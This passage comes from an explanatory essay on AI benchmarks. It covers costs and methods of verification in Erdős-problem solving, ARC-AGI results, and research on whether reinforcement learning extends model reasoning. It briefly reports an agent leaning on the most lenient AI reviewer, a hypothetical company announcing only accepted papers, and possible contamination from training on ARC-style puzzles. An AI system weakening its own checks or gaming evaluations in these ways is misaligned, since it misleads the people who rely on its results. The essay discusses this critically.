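It was also expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the official run. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. Astra might still be able to solve those problems, because each got only about three attempts on average. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

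Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The record counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so 17 is not a model's score. Adamczewski and Bloom had complained that earlier announcements by AI companies reported successes without the number of attempts. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a model usually solves such problems or succeeds once in a thousand tries.

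### What an exact check costs

Even with Lean, someone has to translate the question correctly, because the kernel can only establish that a proof matches the formal statement. When OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that mathematicians still had to confirm that each statement expressed the original problem and to judge whether the result mattered. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Erdős's problem 741, which was hard to translate because the word "density" has several technical meanings. An earlier AI system disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version is still open.

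The answer also has to be written in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. A model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose, according to Epoch AI. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the prose version could cite. Checking a finished Lean proof takes little human effort, but a model may find a correct argument and still fail because formalising it takes too much work.

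The alternative is to write a checking program for each problem. This works when the solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI has a separate collection of such problems and says the collection's main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and their checkers take so much work. In July 2026 it removed two problems whose checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the vast majority of open problems ask for a general proof and don't fit this format.

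### Research that no program can grade

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research whose results nobody could easily check. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

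The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. They objected to the choice of data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and unclear writing. A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems.

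The agents made one main run per question rather than repeatedly sampling whole papers. Within each run, the agent revised its draft after reviews from a separate copy of the model and from outside AI tools. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the copy never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but did not start again with a different approach.

The experiment does not show that the agents failed because no one could check their work easily. The questions differed from Erdős problems in many other ways, and the agents had far fewer attempts than AlphaEvolve makes. Sampling 100 papers per question might have produced a good one, but it would then have been hard to find, since the original authors could hardly review 100 papers in depth.

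The AI reviewers might have done that job. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts and consistently rejected weak drafts. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both final papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. The one lenient tool, however, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. An agent that can choose which reviewer to believe effectively has a much weaker check, because a bad paper only has to get past the most lenient reviewer.

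Human review is also a noisy check. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A company could therefore generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the acceptances. It would be sampling and selecting, with conference reviewers as the verifier, and an accepted paper would be poor evidence of the quality of the system's usual papers.

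Kirgis and colleagues knew about these weaknesses and chose reviewers who had spent months on the same questions. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study covers only two questions, and its core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also ran on models older than Astra. The study is good evidence that these agents failed at these questions, but weaker evidence about open-ended research in general.

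### Solving problems and choosing them

On one reading of these results, the method's need for a check hardly matters, because many problems have a usable one and their number is growing. Lean has already extended checking from objects that a program can test to any conjecture that someone can state formally. The mathematician Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine that recent AI models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. Parts of AI research can be checked too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at measurable tasks, such as improving small language models. Chollet and colleagues expect steady progress as people look for valuable problems that they can afford to make checkable, though many problems, they think, will remain too expensive for now.

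On the other reading, the hard part of intelligence is knowing what would count as success, and people do that part before the sampling starts. Bloom picked 68 of 652 open conjectures because he judged that their solutions would matter. He and Adamczewski say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right statement of a key lemma than to prove it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, expected Astra to do best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He called this view very tentative because he wrote it on the day of the model's release.

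The second reading fits the ARC-AGI-1 and 2 puzzles well, because each puzzle's author supplies the demonstrations that define success. It fits ARC-AGI-3 less well, because nobody tells the player the goal of a game, and Astra still worked out what to do on nearly every level. But a game shows when the player has completed a level, whereas a research project doesn't show when it has succeeded.

Kirgis and colleagues' results do not entirely support the second reading either. The AI reviewers could list serious faults in the papers, so the models could apply at least some standards of good research. But the reviewers mixed the worst faults with minor ones, and the agents did not act on them. A more direct test would have agents write many papers on one question, let AI reviewers choose the best, and ask experts to compare it with papers picked at random. If the chosen papers were clearly better,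 sampling and selecting would be useful even where nobody can write a quick check of the answer.

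## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and into the models

Greenblatt and most of his successors built their systems for one puzzle format. If their scores were a step toward general intelligence, the same methods should also do well on later tests, and later models should solve with a single answer the problems that earlier models solved only by sampling thousands of answers.

### From one version of ARC-AGI to the next

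The table lists four models' scores across the versions. Claude Opus 4.6's ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores come from Vahdati and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores from Alberto, and Claude Opus 5's from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, official harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 as released, medium setting (April 2025) | 53% | 3.0% | – |
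| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

The released o3's score fell steeply, from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The o3 preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 isn't comparable with the 3.0%, because the preview was a different model. In December 2024, ARC Prize expected that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce the preview's score to under 30% even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would still score over 95%.

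The second version is harder for people too, but their average score fell by only about a fifth, while o3 lost nearly all of its score. The average online worker solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because different people took the two tests.

That does not prove that o3's skill was narrow, because small errors add up on longer problems. Vahdati and colleagues say that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, whereas many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need several steps that depend on one another. As an illustration, if an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes two steps and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes eleven, a solver that gets each step right 73% of the time will solve 53% of the shorter puzzles and 3% of the longer ones. At 99% per step, it will solve 98% of the shorter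 puzzles and 90% of the longer ones, which is close to what Opus 5 scored. Reliability could therefore explain both the fall and the recovery without a different kind of intelligence. This doesn't explain where the extra reliability came from, and practice on similar puzzles could have supplied it.

Vahdati and colleagues instead find that program search, neural networks and mixtures of the two all do two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2. They infer a fundamental limit on combining rules. But the falls for individual systems vary far more. Opus 4.6 did 1.4 times worse on the second version, the released o3 about 18 times worse, and the ARChitects' 2024 system about 22 times worse. Dividing the best competition score of 2024 by the best of 2025 does give 2.3, but those scores came from different systems, and NVIDIA's team had built the later one for the later test. The survey also took the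 low scores of systems on small budgets as evidence that companies were using expensive computation to cover up the limit, but a competition entry on a small budget scored 91.25% in December 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not comparable with those on the first two versions, because they depend on how many moves a player uses. A player would score about 0.5% by finishing only the introductory level of every five-level game and taking three to four times the baseline number of moves. The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.50%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% when ARC Prize analysed 160 of their games. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness by December with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for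 GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Generality or preparation

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised particular items, and unpublished puzzles guard against that. Chollet and colleagues describe another form, which they call knowledge overfitting. If a model was trained on enough puzzles of the same type as the hidden ones, each hidden puzzle will resemble puzzles in its training data, even if none of the hidden ones leaked.

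*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could cause this. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then repeats the process. This could produce millions of puzzles, enough to leave the model little or nothing to work out during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, though it cannot tell whether anyone intended it.

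Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes for 3 and 6, which the prompt had not mentioned. A model picking two different colours at random from the ten would match both codes about once in 90 tries, so Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC data. Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this exposure helped.

Testers could measure part of this by replacing the ten digits with arbitrary letters, which would leave every rule intact but hide the familiar code. A large drop in the score would show that the model relied on the format. If the score held up, the model might still have practised the types of rule that puzzle authors tend to choose, which no change of symbols would reveal.

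For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and designed the hidden ones to be unlike them, which makes studying the public games less useful. A company could still generate thousands of games with the same grid and controls, and every model with a large gain came out after the format was public. That timing is consistent with companies preparing for the format, but also with models becoming better at reasoning.

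A test that fewer developers target can help separate the two explanations. One is Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of that genre, though the results don't show what data Anthropic used.

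Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that a single bad game could be an isolated lapse. He noted that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were broad but much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because halving the number of moves on an ARC-AGI-3 level can quadruple its score. Opus 5 probably did get better at unfamiliar games, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

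Ning also compared interactive games with programming, where models first mastered a few well-known coding tests, then competitions that were regularly updated, and now work as coding agents. If games follow the same course, preparing models for one test after another will gradually produce a broad skill. Chollet could answer that his definition distinguishes skill gained from training data from intelligence. For users, the distinction matters only on tasks that nobody has prepared the model for.

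### Training a model on its own successes

Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with no outside system choosing among thousands of its answers. That is ten points higher than the o3 preview scored with 1,024 samples per puzzle. Unless Anthropic's service samples many answers behind its interface, which outsiders cannot check, one or two answers now score higher than 1,024 samples did in 2024.

*ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain-of-thought, or written reasoning, began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3, and that OpenAI later developed it in-house and sold it as o1. A developer can similarly move a search into a model by training the model on what the search finds.

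SOAR, the system in Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer's *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, does this for ARC puzzles by alternating between search and learning. In the search phase, a language model writes programs and revises the promising ones, much as in Berman's system. In the learning phase, SOAR turns these attempts into problems with known solutions and fine-tunes the model on them, so the next search starts with a better model.

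SOAR can turn even a failed attempt into a useful training example, so the model can learn from a puzzle it has never solved. In the invented puzzle from the first section, a program that erases the largest shape is wrong. But if SOAR runs that program on the same inputs and records the grids it produces, those inputs and outputs form a different puzzle, which the program solves correctly.

SOAR trains the model both to write programs and to revise them, and training on either task improved performance on the other. With further adaptation on the test puzzles, it solved 52% of the public test set. That figure is the share of puzzles solved, although Chollet and colleagues' report describes it as an improvement. SOAR still searches during the test, so its result shows that training makes search more productive, without showing that training can replace it.

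How much such a loop can improve a model depends on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of a correct program. If the model starts out solving a puzzle once in 3,000 tries, it will solve it more than half the time after 12 rounds. If it starts out solving the puzzle once in ten billion tries, a search of a few thousand programs will almost certainly find no correct program to reinforce, and progress will depend on what the model learns from other puzzles.

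SOAR's loop is also nearly identical to the one that *ARC-AGI-3* describes as a route to contamination. In both, a model produces solutions, a program checks which problems they solve, and the developer trains the model on the results. Whether this is learning or overfitting depends on how well the trained model does on tasks other than ARC puzzles.

### Likelier solutions or new ones

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers is a related method that AI companies use on a much larger scale, mostly in mathematics and programming. In common versions, the model writes several answers to each problem and learns nothing if all of them are wrong, because there is no better answer to favour.

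Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with the same models after such training. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but with enough samples the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths the trained models used, and that training had added no new reasoning ability.

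An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 problems on one try, and a 2% chance on each of another 50. Training raises the chance to 90% on the first group and to 60% on half of the second, but lowers it to nearly zero on the other 25 problems. The table gives the expected number of problems with at least one correct sample.

| Samples per problem | Base model | After training |
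|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 60 |
| 8 | 55 | 75 |
| 64 | 86 | 75 |
| 256 | 100 | 75 |

If training only makes existing solutions likelier, no amount of training a model on its own successes would let it solve problems that the base model couldn't already solve with enough samples. In that case, a search like Greenblatt's would show in advance what a trained model will later do in one try, which would support his view that the base model already had the ability.

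If training produces solutions that the base model could not have found, each search can build on the last, as AlphaZero's did in board games. Sampling and selecting would then help machines acquire new abilities, at least in subjects where answers are easy to check.

The claim that the base model already contains every reasoning path is meaningful only with a limit on the number of samples, because a model that gives every text some probability trivially contains every path. Researchers often set the limit at 256 samples and treat the problems solved within it as the model's reasoning boundary. That boundary is blurred, because a model that solves a problem on average once in 370 tries has only an even chance of solving it within 256.

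*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues against judging training by the total number of problems solved. It follows individual problems through training and finds that a fair number of those the base model had failed in 256 samples become solvable, both on familiar kinds of mathematics and on a separate benchmark. The total hides these gains because the model stops solving an even larger number of other problems. Suppose the invented example included 20 more problems that the base model practically never solved, and training made ten of them solvable. Even with those ten, the trained model's total at 256 samples would be 85, still well below the base model's 100.

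Some of these discoveries could be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 370 tries on average and misses it in the first 256 samples, it would have an even chance of solving it in the next 256 without any training. A second experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight tries, coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

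*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions whether making solutions likelier is really different from producing new ones. It argues that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will succeed about once in 56 million tries. If training on easier problems raises the chance per step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would have found the complete solution by sampling from it.

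This reply seems the most useful because it also answers an argument on Yue's side. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a finding by Meng and colleagues that reinforcement learning never introduces a token that the base model would not have considered at that point. They conclude that the training can only sharpen the model's choices. But a new proof can consist entirely of steps its author already knew, each unremarkable in its place.

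The same survey mentions two other ways to extend the boundary. The ProRL paper argues that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped too soon, and that longer training on unfamiliar tasks leads to new solutions. Yue and colleagues themselves found that a model can gain coverage by learning from a stronger model's answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on that approach. Its method uses sampling to find problems near or beyond the boundary, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new patterns reliable. Scores for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models rose with both one sample and 256. This is good evidence that training can extend the boundary, but not that a model can do so on its own, since the new patterns came from the teacher.

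*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) is closer to Yue's position. It examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic and concluded that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but does not change those representations. Arithmetic is a narrow case, though, and a model could learn to combine steps in new ways without changing how it represents errors.

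Both sides agree that training often makes models lose solutions. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training models for reasoning and for search advertising, also describes models that no longer solve some problems their base versions could. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps where the model's most common answer is right, and does harm where the model produces the right answer less often than a wrong one. A simple vote also fails on these problems, and repeated sampling with a good check helps most on them, so a developer who trains for the best single answer may end up with a model that does worse when many answers are sampled. The paper proposes that training should treat preserving rare correct solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones as separate aims.

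According to the survey's summary of the dispute, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. It mostly improves the model's choices on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may produce something new near the edge of the model's ability. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where the models have seen a lot of related text, so it doesn't show what would happen with a kind of task that the training did not include.

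### Freezing the method

In a direct test of generality, developers would fix the whole method in advance, including the model, prompts, tools, number of samples and rule for choosing an answer. If the method includes training during the test, as SOAR's does, they would fix the training procedure but let the weights change. Other people who don't know the method would then create a new kind of task. Testers would run the fixed method on it, and also run the same model with one answer per task, to see how much the sampling and selecting added.

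A general method should still add something on new tasks, whereas the gain from engineering for one test should shrink or vanish. The result would depend on how different the new tasks were, so the testers would need several kinds. Greenblatt's system could probably handle letter sequences with worked examples after a change of format, although even that change would break the rules of the test. It could not play a game, because there would be no demonstration pairs to run its programs on.

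Some published networks would fail much earlier. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public copy of the small network that won the 2025 paper prize. The network receives a learned identification code with each puzzle. With the correct codes, it solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle contributed 10.75 percentage points of that score. With a blank or random code, it solved none. The network had not simply memorised the answers, since the evaluation puzzles had their own codes. But Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each code may retrieve a stored procedure, and they question how easily anyone could apply the network to a new puzzle that has no code.

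ARC-AGI-2 was an approximate version of the test, because ARC Prize ran older solvers on puzzles their developers had never seen. The ARChitects' system solved 2.5% of them. That counts against the system, but the new puzzles kept the same format and were harder, so the low score may partly reflect difficulty rather than novelty. ARC-AGI-3 introduced a new format, interactive games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released the month before the launch, scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.50% on the games. The format was not completely unknown, since ARC Prize had published six preview games in 2025. The model's skill at grid puzzles helped it little in the games, at least with a harness that gave it a poor memory.

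The closest study of a frozen method is an experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses with access to only three public games, then ran the harnesses on the whole public set. The results were extremely uneven. The harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0% on another, BP35.

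The paper concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder also describes the 97.1% as a result on a known game. But TR87 is not one of the three games the paper lists, so by the paper's own account, the harness also succeeded on a game for which nobody had built it. Two games are too few to show how often that happens. All the games also come from one studio and share the same grid and controls, so the experiment tests transfer to new games, not to a new kind of task.

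Case and Danger adapted AlexNot, their search program for ARC puzzles, to look for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. The new version rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy data. Searching for a short program that explains the data therefore works in more than one field. However, Case and Danger had to build a separate version to find equations, so they did some of the transfer themselves.

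The same caution applies to the winners of the 2026 competitions. Tufa Labs and Yi-Chia Chen took the first two places on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen finished only 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs on the ARC-AGI-3 games and nearly 12 points ahead of the third-place team. These results show that some developers can build strong solvers for two very different formats. They would be evidence that a solver itself carries over to new tasks only if the same solver had entered both contests unchanged.

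Someone could soon run a better test. The winning systems are open source and work offline, so anyone can keep copies from December 2026. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. If the old systems can run in its format, testers could try them on the new tasks before the systems' developers have had a chance to prepare.
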